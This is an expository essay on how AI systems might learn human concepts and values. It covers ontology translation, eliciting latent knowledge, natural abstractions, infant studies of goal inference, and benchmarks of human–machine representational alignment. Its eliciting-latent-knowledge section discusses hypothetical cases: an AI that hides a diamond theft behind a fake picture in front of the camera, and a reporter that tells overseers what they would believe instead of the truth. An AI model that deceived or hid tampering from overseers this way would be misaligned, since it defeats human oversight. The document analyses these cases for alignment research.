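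A designer could avoid such crises by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this for much the same reason as Wentworth does. People build a machine to change something in the world, and a sensor signal is only a proxy that the machine may try to manipulate.

He instead looks for a function φ that gives, for each state of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state of the old one. The utility of a new state t is then

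U_new(t) = Σ φ(s | t) × U_old(s), summed over the old states s

To find φ, a program looks for a second function that translates in the opposite direction, and adjusts the two until either model can be used in place of the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensations.

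De Blanc tested this on an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that there are five squares. The best translation that the program found was close to this:

| New square | Corresponds to old square |
| --- | --- |
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
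| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect. But if the agent had wanted to stand on old square 2, new square 2 would be worth 1 and new square 3 about 0.5. It is hard to say whether that is correct, because the original goal doesn't cover a square that only half matches old square 2.

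De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite-state models that share the same sensors and actions, and would take too much computation for large ones. In the corridor, different starting points led the program to different solutions, and he reported the best of ten runs.

The method is also limited because it preserves only the role a state plays in prediction. If contented ghosts bring good harvests in a woman's old model, the state that best fits that role in the new model may be something like fertile soil. She might be glad of the soil but not accept it as what she had wanted for her ancestors.

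### Asking the machine what it knows

The AI's model of the world may contain facts that a person needs but can't see. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider how to extract these facts. In their example, an AI runs a vault that protects a diamond. A predictor takes in a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best.

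Some of these action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere, so it would be enough if people could find out from the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

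The obvious approach is to add a "reporter" to the predictor, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. The designers train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it will answer honestly in other cases. Christiano and colleagues think this might work, but describe two reporters that the same training could produce.

The direct translator works out the value of each variable in the human's model from the variables in the predictor's. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the three places includes it. The human simulator works out what a person who saw the actions and the predicted video would believe, without using the predictor's information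 about where the diamond is.

| Case | Predicted video | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing happens | diamond | yes | yes |
| clumsy theft | empty pedestal | no | no |
| theft behind a fake picture | diamond | no | yes |

People can answer reliably only in the first two cases, where the honest reporter and the simulator agree, so the two score equally well in training. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it reproduces those mistakes. A machine that relied on the simulator would be free to choose the third case, much as the machine with the pictures was free to silence the reporters.

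Christiano and colleagues consider three ways of collecting better data. One is to have a human operator secretly tamper with the vault and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws, and the operator exploits one while an observer thinks to check only three others. A reporter that imitates the observer would now get the answer wrong, while one that checks for all hundred flaws would get it right. But the second reporter would still be fooled by an attack based on physics that no human understands.

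AI assistants could teach people that physics. But explaining a discovery to people may take far more computation than training a network to use it, so people could still understand less physics than the predictor uses.

The last idea is to search directly for the change to the human's model that would make her predictions most accurate, and have her adopt it. In the worst case, the best model has no variables for diamonds or robbers, so she can no longer use it to answer the question. This is the pointers problem again. *ARC's first technical report*, a short post from the Alignment Research Center announcing the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

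Better data may not separate the reporters, so designers might try to favour the translator another way. One proposal was to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state, which a pure human simulator ignores. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this proposal. It uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. Its answers vary as required, but they don't depend on what happened to the diamond.

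These counterexamples are all hypothetical. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that will still work on machines far more capable than people. They haven't shown that a reporter trained today would simulate humans, and they think even the simplest training could plausibly produce an honest one. They also limit the problem to plain questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. A reporter that answered all such questions correctly would reveal the hidden genocide, but its designers would still have to decide what to do about ghosts and depression.

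### Concepts that any good model would contain

Matching concepts would be much easier if very different minds tended to arrive at the same ones. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they do. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay against the hypothesis, describes it as the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems should converge on certain compact summaries of the information relevant for prediction.

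One argument that different minds converge on the same concepts comes from how people learn words. A one-megabyte image consists of eight million bits. A learner who considered every possible way of dividing such images into dogs and non-dogs would need about 2 to the power of 8,000,000 labelled examples. People usually need between one and five. According to the essay *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, they must have done nearly all the learning before they heard the word, by noticing patterns in the world that other people notice too. This argument is much stronger for convergence among humans, who have similar brains and senses, than for convergence between humans and machines. Researchers have measured convergence between humans and machines directly in neural networks, and the results are given later.

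Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions under which a concept must carry over from one mind to another. They take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable Λ natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ reveals nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

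The essay's simplest example is a pair of pictures. One artist draws random green and purple lines, then passes on a copy with only the green ones, and a second artist adds new purple lines to the copy. To make this as small as possible, suppose there is room for one line of each colour, and that a coin toss decides whether to draw it. An onlooker who wants to use the first picture to predict the second could remember various things:

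| What the onlooker remembers | Mediation | Redundancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | no | yes |
| whether there is a green line | yes | yes |
| the whole first picture | yes | no |

If she remembers nothing, the pictures are still connected, because a green line in one guarantees a green line in the other. If she remembers the whole first picture, she has everything relevant to the second, but also an irrelevant purple line, which nobody could recover from the second picture. The green line is exactly the information the two pictures share.

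Suppose a person and a machine each have a model of the two pictures. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each model's latent variable satisfies mediation. They prove that the person's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the machine's, whatever latent the machine uses, if and only if the person's latent is natural.

The machine's latent mediates between the two pictures, so it must contain whatever links them. That includes the green line, which can be read off either picture. Conversely, the machine might use the whole first picture or the whole second picture as its latent, since both mediate. If the person's latent is a function of each of these, it can be worked out from either picture alone, which means it is redundant.

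Few real concepts meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure the remaining uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and someone tosses it two thousand times. The person's concept is whether the first thousand tosses were mostly heads, while the machine's model uses the exact bias. The second thousand tosses nearly always have the same majority as the first, so seeing them leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the person's concept. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that concept. The machine can therefore translate "mostly heads" almost perfectly, even though its model has no variable for it.

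Often no natural latent exists. With only three tosses of the coin, the bias still mediates between them, but a single toss is far too little to estimate it, and no other variable does better. The clearest example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be measured from any reasonably large portion of the gas. Once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in a distant one.

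### What the theorem assumes

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people and machines would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world. In the vault example, the theorem could at best show that a direct translator is possible for a concept like "diamond", and training might still produce the human simulator instead.

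The person and the AI must also agree in their predictions. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a 2026 essay sympathetic to the approach, stresses that latents are relative to an environment. Aliens might lack our concepts until they had observed Earth. Language models have mostly observed human-written text and very little of the physical world, so their environment differs considerably from a person's. If a person expects contented ghosts to improve the harvest and the AI doesn't, the theorem doesn't apply to any part of the world where that belief changes the person's predictions.

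The redundancy requirement is in tension with the pointers problem. Wentworth had emphasised that people care about things they can't determine from their data, such as whether a smile is genuine, but a natural latent has to be recoverable, at least approximately, from each of two parts of the world. The person doesn't have to observe those parts, so a stranger's happiness might qualify if both her diary and her friends' memories reveal it. If she has hidden it from everyone, the theorem doesn't guarantee that a machine's model contains it.

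A more basic weakness of the earlier mathematics was that its theorems mostly concerned infinitely many variables, whereas people form abstractions from a finite number of things. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) raised this problem in *Natural Abstractions*, which also formalised several of Wentworth's proofs and criticised the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Nate Soares of MIRI, who shares the hope behind the programme, questioned Wentworth at length and could not find anything the theory implied about windows, of which there are finitely many. He also complained that Wentworth's claims in English went well beyond what the mathematics supported.

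Wentworth agreed with the criticism about infinity and later admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The 2025 theorem largely resolves this criticism, since it needs only two variables and allows for errors of a stated size.

Chan and colleagues also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that physics supplies a division, because nearby things interact directly and distant things don't. One of the critics then pointed out that physicists also describe a cloud of particles by its centre of mass and each particle's distance from it, which mixes information from everywhere in the cloud. The 2025 paper openly assumes the disputed point, that both minds can agree on some way of splitting what they observe into X₁ and X₂. The theorem can therefore extend the overlap between their ontologies only if a little overlap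 already exists.

The critics also worried that nobody had run major experiments on a hypothesis Wentworth considered mostly empirical. He answered that he was looking for the right theory first and ran small experiments when they helped. Soares doubted that even a successful theory would identify human values. He suspected that any definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include windows would include a huge number of them, and that the ones a mind uses would depend on its design, training and goals.

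### Chairs and honesty

Judging whether Soares is right requires examining particular concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for reusing a few examples, such as gases, dogs and biased coins, and for connecting them too loosely to the mathematics. They very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty or goodness, although much of the alignment debate is about such values. The essay proposes cases to work through carefully, but doesn't yet work through them. The cases range from balls, oranges and an enclosed gas to a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness.

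A reader suggested adding chairs, and doubted that "chair" is a natural abstraction. Rocking chairs, stools and aeroplane seats vary a lot physically. They are alike in that one person can sit on them, which seems a different kind of unity from that of dogs or a gas.

*Natural Latents: The Concepts* considers two large random groups of dogs, because a single dog may be unusual, such as one with only three legs. Either group is enough to estimate the general properties of dogs, and once these are known, the dogs in one group reveal little about those in the other. Chairs seem to pass the same test, since two groups of a thousand chairs would have nearly the same average seat height. But two random halves of almost any large collection would also pass, including all objects that weigh between two and three kilograms. The test finds the general properties of a category it is given, so it can't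 show that another mind would use that category.

According to the essay, this looks circular, but minds first find the categories by clustering, which means grouping things whose properties go together. Dogs probably form such a cluster because their common ancestry gives them thousands of shared features that an alien biologist could discover. Chairs have much less in common, and a machine that ignored people might group stools with small tables and rocking chairs with cradles. Trying to predict where people sit would give it good reason to group chairs as people do, so it may need some understanding of what people want before it has the concept of a chair.

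Honesty raises a different difficulty, which another reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* illustrated with ant traps. Ants mistake the poison in the trap for food and carry it home. The trap deceives them, but few people would call its owner dishonest, apparently because honesty applies to communication and nobody thinks of ants as creatures we communicate with. A very capable machine could likewise have exactly the human concept of honesty, correctly match it to the human word, and still not apply it to its dealings with us.

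## How children come to understand people and wanting

Children aren't given a list of states and actions either, but by age five they can watch a puppet choose snacks and work out which one it likes best. To study how this ability develops, psychologists have mainly timed how long babies look at things, because babies can do little else on request.

### Faces

Many experiments on newborns use two patterns made of the same dark blobs, placed where the eyes and mouth of a face would be in one pattern and elsewhere in the other. Newborns tend to look more at the face-like pattern. A textbook figure, Macmillan's *Newborns' preference for faces*, reports that Italian newborns looked at it for nearly twice as long, and that Canadian newborns had the same preference at an average age of 53 minutes. Turati (2002), in *Newborns' preference for faces*, cites five studies between 1975 and 1999 that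 found such a preference.

*Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* notes that most studies find no such preference between one and three months of age, and that it returns after about three and a half months. Morton and Johnson (1991) proposed two mechanisms in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*. CONSPEC, which is innate information about the structure of a face, directs a newborn's gaze. CONLERN learns what people look like, and doesn't affect where a baby looks until the age of two months.

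Researchers still dispute what newborns are responding to in a face. A face has more elements in its upper half than in its lower half, and the part of the retina that covers the upper visual field is more sensitive. *Face Processing in Early Development* describes an experiment in which newborns preferred any pattern with more elements at the top, whether or not it looked like a face. The four experiments in *Face preference at birth* partly supported both sides, because newborns preferred blobs in the right places for a face but also patterns whose level of detail suited their blurry vision.

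Newborns have usually had some hours to look at people before anyone tests them. Chicks can be kept from seeing any face before a test, so Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011) tested newly hatched chicks as well in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*. According to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, chicks and tortoises that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. This makes it likely that some of the human bias towards faces is innate, though the bias may be little more than a preference for top-heavy shapes.

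### Reaches and detours

Woodward (1998), in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*, tested whether babies see a reach as directed at something. Nine-month-olds watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, for example a ball on the left and not a bear on the right, until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys. In some trials the person reached to the new side for the ball, and in others to the old side for the bear. The babies looked longer when the person grasped the bear, even though the arm movement was familiar. They didn't react this way when an inanimate object had done the reaching. Six-month-olds also looked longer at a person's reach for the new toy.

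Before the swap, "she wants the ball" and "she wants whatever is on the left" fit the reaches equally well, much as several reward functions fit one cup of tea. The babies' surprise suggests they already favoured the first explanation. They must have brought that assumption to the scene, because the reaches didn't support it over the second.

*Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) found that babies inferred the goals of reaches they could not yet perform, so they may not need to learn what reaching is for by doing it. They could still have learned it by watching adults, which babies do for months before any of these experiments.

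Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, asked whether babies expect actions to be sensible as well as directed at a goal. Twelve-month-olds watched an animation in which one figure got past a barrier to reach another. After the barrier disappeared, the babies looked longer if the figure repeated its detour than if it took the new, direct route. They apparently expected it to change its path once the detour served no purpose, which is close to how Kenton and colleagues define an agent.

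A baby might expect something to take the short route to a goal without having any idea of wanting. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a state of the world, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a state of the chicken. The paper argues that one-year-olds use the first kind of explanation, a "teleological stance" that attributes no mental states, and that children later extend it to include beliefs and desires. Looking times can't easily settle which kind babies use, since both predict the short route.

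### How solid the looking-time results are

Critics say that such experiments are small and noisy, and that babies may simply look longer at whatever is visually new. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies of 1,899 babies aged 3 to 12 months. Some studies concerned agents and others physical objects, such as a ball that hovers in mid-air. Babies looked about 2.1 seconds (roughly 25 per cent) longer at unexpected events than at expected ones. The difference was 0.29 standard deviations, and 62 of the 76 studies found a difference in the predicted direction.

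Some of this effect may be due to publication bias. One of two tests found signs of it, and correcting for it by one method reduced the effect to 0.166, which is small but still above zero. Kunin and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that babies respond only to visual novelty. Babies who got bored faster with the first scene reacted more strongly than other babies to a new but expected scene, but not to an unexpected one. If both reactions came from a single process, boredom should have affected them alike.

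Averages over many studies don't confirm every individual claim. Ganglmayer (2019) directly replicated an experiment by Cannon and Woodward on where babies look before an action is complete, and didn't find the same result. The babies anticipated that a movement would follow its old path rather than go to its old goal. Anticipating an action may be harder than noticing afterwards that it was odd, so this doesn't refute the 1998 experiment, but it limits how far we can say babies' understanding guides their predictions.

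The best-known claim about babies' moral sense is in doubt. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another up a hill to one that pushes it down. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) mentions two failures to replicate such findings and a meta-analysis that supported them overall. Since then ManyBabies, a consortium of infancy laboratories, has repeated the hill experiment in dozens of laboratories and found no preference for the helper. It would be unwise to base a theory of value learning on the assumption that babies can already tell good people from bad.

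### Costs and rewards

Older children can make finer distinctions. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people, from infancy onwards, assume that others choose whatever gives them the most reward for the least cost:

utility of a plan = reward of its outcome − cost of its actions

P(plan) ∝ exp(utility / κ)

κ measures how noisily the person chooses, so it is the inverse of Ramachandran and Amir's α. An observer uses Bayes' theorem to infer the costs and rewards from the person's actions. This is nearly the same inference as IRL, but it separates the cost of an action from the value of its outcome.

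In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet called Ernie choose between crackers and cookies. When both were equally far away he took the crackers, and when the cookies were closer he took the cookies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking to a near treat costs him 1 and to a far one 3. His two choices then imply

crackers − 1 > cookies − 1, so crackers > cookies

cookies − 1 > crackers − 3, so crackers − cookies < 2

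Ernie therefore likes crackers better, but by less than 2. A child who only counted his choices would call it a tie, but the children said that he preferred crackers.

Another experiment tested the reverse inference. One puppet liked crackers more than cookies, and another liked both equally. The cookies were on a low box and the crackers on a high one, and both puppets took cookies. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers. That puppet would have taken the crackers unless the extra effort of climbing outweighed its preference. The other puppet would have taken the cookies if the high box took any extra effort at all, so its choice revealed little about whether it could climb.

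The same logic explains when an action is good evidence of a want. Someone who climbs a mountain to see a view must care about the view, whereas someone who glances at it from a train may or may not. Declining an easy favour is better evidence of what a person wants than declining a difficult one. Even two-year-olds seem to apply this logic. When two puppets refused to help make a toy play music, the children judged the one that found the toy difficult to be nicer.

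An observer can still split any action into costs and rewards in several ways. A man who runs round a park and ends up where he started has either spent effort for nothing or enjoyed the running. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that people treat actions as costs and outcomes as rewards by default, and consider alternatives only if that fails. This default is plausibly one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann thought people share but cannot state. A designer could write it into an observer as a prior.

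It is less clear how much of this babies understand. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether babies have a general notion of cost or only a narrower one, such as a preference for short paths. They also suggest that infants may assume that everyone knows the exact costs and rewards of their actions. Like the standard IRL observer, such an infant would misjudge Alice, who avoids her favourite bakery because she doesn't know how to get in. By four, children no longer assume this. They watched two puppets choose one unfamiliar fruit over another, after which one puppet said "yuck", and they correctly identified that puppet as the one that had never seen the fruits before.

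The theory describes how people think others make decisions, which can differ from how they actually make them. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues point out that someone who fails to do a small favour may have wanted to help but planned badly, and that onlookers may wrongly conclude that she didn't care. An observer that copied people's intuitive theory would make the same mistake. That observer would still be better than one with no theory of wanting, and people would at least find its mistakes familiar.

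### What genes can specify

Many developmental psychologists think that babies start life with some knowledge of agents. In Elizabeth Spelke's version of this view, humans have a few innate systems of "core knowledge", one of which represents agents as things that act efficiently towards goals. A baby with such a system would already know that people want things, but would have to learn what particular people want. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues leave open the possibility that some form of their calculus is present from birth. Liu (2021), summarizing her research on infants, also treats it as an open question whether babies share older children's reasoning abilities or acquire them through experience.

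Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, rejects innate concepts of this kind. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an essay he last revised in 2025, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, mainly the cortex, and a "Steering Subsystem" in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify the Steering Subsystem's circuits, but everything a person understands about the world is in the learning part. This makes social instincts hard to explain. If an acquaintance called Rita implies that Byrnes is stupid, he feels stung. His concepts of Rita, politics and sarcasm are patterns of neurons that formed during his life and would be different in anyone else, so genes can't contain instructions to connect those particular neurons to an innate reaction.

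Saying that the brain learns the connection isn't enough, because learning needs a signal that marks some responses as right and others as wrong. Byrnes explains where the signal might come from by means of goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching:

1. A simple image processor in the gosling's midbrain reacts to anything roughly like a mother. It is crude enough to accept a boot or a box.
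2. When it reacts, it sends a training signal to a separate learning circuit, which receives the gosling's current, much richer perceptions as input.
3. The circuit adjusts its connections until those perceptions produce a strong output. In nature, they are nearly always perceptions of the real mother.
4. After the critical period the training stops, and the circuit keeps responding to that particular individual.
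5. Its output runs along a route that genes have laid down in advance, so other innate circuits can use it, for instance to make being near her rewarding.

The genes supply a rough detector, a time limit and a place for the result to go, so they don't have to contain a description of the mother. Byrnes finds this account plausible but says he hasn't read enough about imprinting to know whether it is correct.

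He sketches a similar mechanism for young children's fear of strangers. Crude cues of sight, sound and smell indicate that an adult is present, and the child's default reaction is fear. If the stranger stays and plays and nothing bad happens, the learning part of the brain comes to predict comfort in that person's company, and this prediction overrides the fear.

Recognising someone's feelings takes another step. When Byrnes watches a man get punched in the stomach, his brain activity overlaps with what would occur if he were punched himself, so he winces slightly. An innate circuit can detect the wince even though it has no concept of the man. Combined with cues that a person is in view, the wince can set off a further reaction. Byrnes stresses that this reaction need not be kind, since envy and pleasure in a rival's misfortune would also depend on detecting what another person feels. *Neuroscience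 of human social instincts* (2026), his later preprint, develops the proposal with visual detectors in the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, and supervised learning in the amygdala.

Newborns' preference for faces fits Byrnes's account well, and the theory of CONSPEC and CONLERN already distinguished a crude innate guide from a learning mechanism. On his account, it also matters less whether newborns prefer faces or just top-heavy patterns, because a detector for top-heavy patterns would still direct babies towards faces if most of the top-heavy things that come close to them are faces.

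Byrnes concedes that a critic could use the puzzle to argue against the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. The infant experiments don't show whether he or the defenders of core knowledge are right. A six-month-old who expects people to keep reaching for the same toy might have an innate concept of goals, or might have learned one from six months of living with people. Experiments on younger babies would be more informative, but Woodward's task gives less clear results at three months. A baby who doesn't react to it may just be unsure whether the toy or its position matters.

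A designer who wants a machine to pick out human beings has much the same problem that Byrnes describes for the genome. She can't say in advance which of the machine's internal patterns will come to represent people, but she may be able to write a rough detector that trains a better one. Imprinting works for goslings because their mothers are usually nearby at the right time. A machine that learned from recordings full of statues, cartoon characters and chatbots couldn't rely on people being the main thing its detector picked up, and might mistake one of these for a person, much as a gosling can imprint on a boot.

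### Copying the brain's way of forming concepts

Sotala's 2015 workshop paper, *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, reviews evidence that the human brain generates its concepts by a relatively limited set of rules and mechanisms. If so, a machine that used similar rules might learn similar concepts. In a comment on *My new paper*, his announcement of the work, Sotala explained that defining a concept means listing necessary and sufficient criteria for it, while specifying one can mean building a system able to learn it. A reader compared specifying a concept to teaching someone about the moon by pointing at it.

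The draft abstract described several "possible complications". A reader objected that the paper itself treated them as core problems, and Sotala agreed. The final abstract, which MIRI published, calls them "major challenges":

- Human thought is embodied. A machine that never sits down might have little reason to group chairs together.
- Human thinking contains leftovers from evolution, which a designer would have no other reason to build.
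- Concepts are social. People settle what counts as a right or a marriage partly by arguing with each other, so a machine could copy the brain's rules exactly and still lack the concept if it had never taken part in a human culture.
- Designers need some way to compare a machine's concepts with a person's, or they can't tell whether the method has worked.

Sotala's *Concept Safety* (2015) also considers whether copying the brain might be unnecessary, because a given task and set of data might have one best organisation that any good learner would find. Jacob Cannell, a commenter, thought this followed from computer science. Sotala answered that the argument also assumes that the same organisation is best for living cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. In support of the first assumption, Cannell pointed out that the visual cortex and most layered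 artificial vision systems learn similar edge detectors as their first stage.

Cannell and Sotala also disagreed about how people understand one another. Cannell argued that the cortex learns everything with one general algorithm and that preconfigured modules are a tiny part of the brain. Sotala accepted that the evidence for a general algorithm was good, but thought that people also have a specialised capacity for modelling one another, and that this capacity is impaired to varying degrees in autistic people. Cannell replied that a disruption of general learning would explain autism more simply. If Sotala is right, a machine that copied only the brain's general learning algorithm might learn about chairs as people do but have trouble learning about people.

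### Infants and machines on the same tests

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021), by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, turns the infant experiments into animations that a machine can watch. Each episode shows an agent's behaviour in eight trials, followed by a test trial. A machine passes if it finds an implausible ending less plausible than the matching plausible one, so guessing would score 50 per cent. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) lists five sets of tasks:

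| Task set | What the machine should expect |
| --- | --- |
| Efficiency | An agent takes an efficient route to its goal, unless it has behaved otherwise before |
| Preference | An agent goes for the object it chose before, even if the object has moved |
| Multi-agent | A different agent may prefer a different object |
| Inaccessible goals | An agent goes for a goal it can reach over one it can't |
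| Instrumental actions | An agent does something else first if that helps it reach its goal |

In 2023 Gala Stojnić and colleagues gave these tasks to 11-month-old babies and to neural networks. The babies expected agents to pursue objects rather than places and to take efficient routes, and the networks failed to match them. When Kunin and colleagues ranked their 76 studies by effect size, the babies' results on preference and efficiency were in the upper half, but their results on the benchmark's other three tasks were in the lowest quarter. Babies count as succeeding when a group of them looks longer on average at the unexpected ending, whereas the benchmark scores a machine on every pair of endings. A machine can therefore fall short of a perfect score and still be more reliable than any single baby.

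The Bayesian model from 2022 got nearly perfect scores on most of the tasks. It uses the eight trials to infer an agent's goals and how efficiently the agent tends to act, then rates how well the ending fits. Its success is evidence that something like the naive utility calculus is enough for the tasks, and that a machine which has it needs only a few trials. But the model's designers supplied the categories of agent and goal, so this doesn't show how a machine could acquire them. The networks of that period had to learn the same expectations from animations, which gave them far less experience of agents than a baby has had by 11 months. Their failure therefore doesn't show that larger networks, or language models trained on what people write about each other, would fail too.

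## Measuring whether machines form human-like concepts, and what that does for value learning

A machine can pass a test designed for babies and still group things differently from how people do. To compare the groupings, researchers find out which things people consider alike and which things the machine represents similarly. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment.

### Four objects, six pairs

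Suppose a woman rates, from 0 to 100, how alike an umbrella, a raincoat, a walking stick and a teapot are. A neural network represents each object as a list of numbers, known as an embedding. Multiplying two embeddings entry by entry and adding up the products shows how similar the network's representations of two objects are. With invented numbers, the results for two networks might look like this:

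| Pair | Woman | Network A | Network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| umbrella, raincoat | 85 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| umbrella, walking stick | 50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| raincoat, walking stick | 25 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| umbrella, teapot | 12 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| raincoat, teapot | 8 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| walking stick, teapot | 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The woman and the networks use different scales, so researchers usually compare only the order of the pairs. Spearman's rank correlation does this with the formula

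ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. It is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Each network swaps two adjacent ranks, so Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94, for both.

Network B is wrong only about whether a raincoat or a walking stick is less like a teapot, which hardly matters. Network A places the umbrella closer to the walking stick than to the raincoat, so a helper that relied on it might bring her the stick on a wet morning. The correlation does not reveal this risk.

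Another method is to show three objects and ask which is the odd one out, assuming the other two are the most alike. Four objects make four such triplets. Network B agrees with the woman on all four, while Network A agrees on three and picks the raincoat where she picks the walking stick. Random guessing would match her answers about a third of the time.

Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a machine has a person's concepts. Rane and colleagues give the example of a language model in which "man" is related to "king" as "woman" is to "queen". They regard such correspondences as clues, but point out that a model may still not use the concepts as people do. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds an objection that philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a network enters the same internal state when it is shown a wolf and when it is shown snow, correlations alone can't establish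 whether the state represents wolves, snow or either of the two.

*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes testing machines with methods from research on infants, animals and patients with brain injuries. It claims that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may point to something essential in what we mean by "concept". The abstract contains no data, so this is only a suggestion. Still, a table of similarities could miss what a person can infer from a concept. Someone who has the concept of an umbrella knows that one full of holes won't keep her dry, but a network could match all six of her ratings without being able to work this out.

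### Foxes, cats and starfish

Odd-one-out questions have exposed a consistent weakness in vision models. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people leave out the starfish, but most vision models leave out the cat because they rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture.

The research behind this example appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels of difference. They also estimated how far people agree with one another, by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others. The percentages of agreement were:

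| Kind of triplet | Original models | Retrained models | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadly different things | 36.1 to 57.4 | 65.7 to 68.6 | 61.9 |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46.0 to 62.9 | 58.9 to 62.9 | 65.9 |
| Two things from one category, one from another | 70.4 to 93.7 | up to 93.2 | 89.2 |

The original models did well when they had to tell one category from another, which is close to what many of them were trained for. When they had to compare broadly different things, the worst barely beat guessing. One model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because they shared a colour, texture or background. If an observer with these representations saw someone take care not to hurt a lizard, it might expect her to be as careful with those plants and fruits.

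The retraining had three steps:

1. The researchers took a strong vision model and fitted a simple transformation, x′ = Wx + b, to its embeddings so that they reproduced human odd-one-out choices about 1,854 objects. They trained it on how divided people were as well as on which answer won. This "teacher" then agreed with people 61.7 per cent of the time, where the highest possible figure was about 66.7.
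2. The teacher answered millions of new odd-one-out questions about a much larger set of pictures. Each question used two pictures from one cluster and one from another.
3. The researchers trained other vision models on the teacher's answers.

Models trained on odd-one-out questions unsurprisingly got better at them. They could even exceed the figure for people, because the researchers scored them against the majority answer, which is easier to predict than one person's. Two other results are more impressive. When the questions compared broadly different things, the retrained models' uncertainty correlated at about 0.5 with how long people took to answer, compared with at most 0.18 for the original models. The retrained models also did better in 32 of 40 tests in which they had to learn categories from one labelled picture each. This kind of improvement would be useful to a machine observing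 human behaviour, because it often has only a few examples of what someone cares about.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two general-purpose models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but worse than the retrained ones. Language training evidently didn't remove the problem in these two models, though newer ones may do better.

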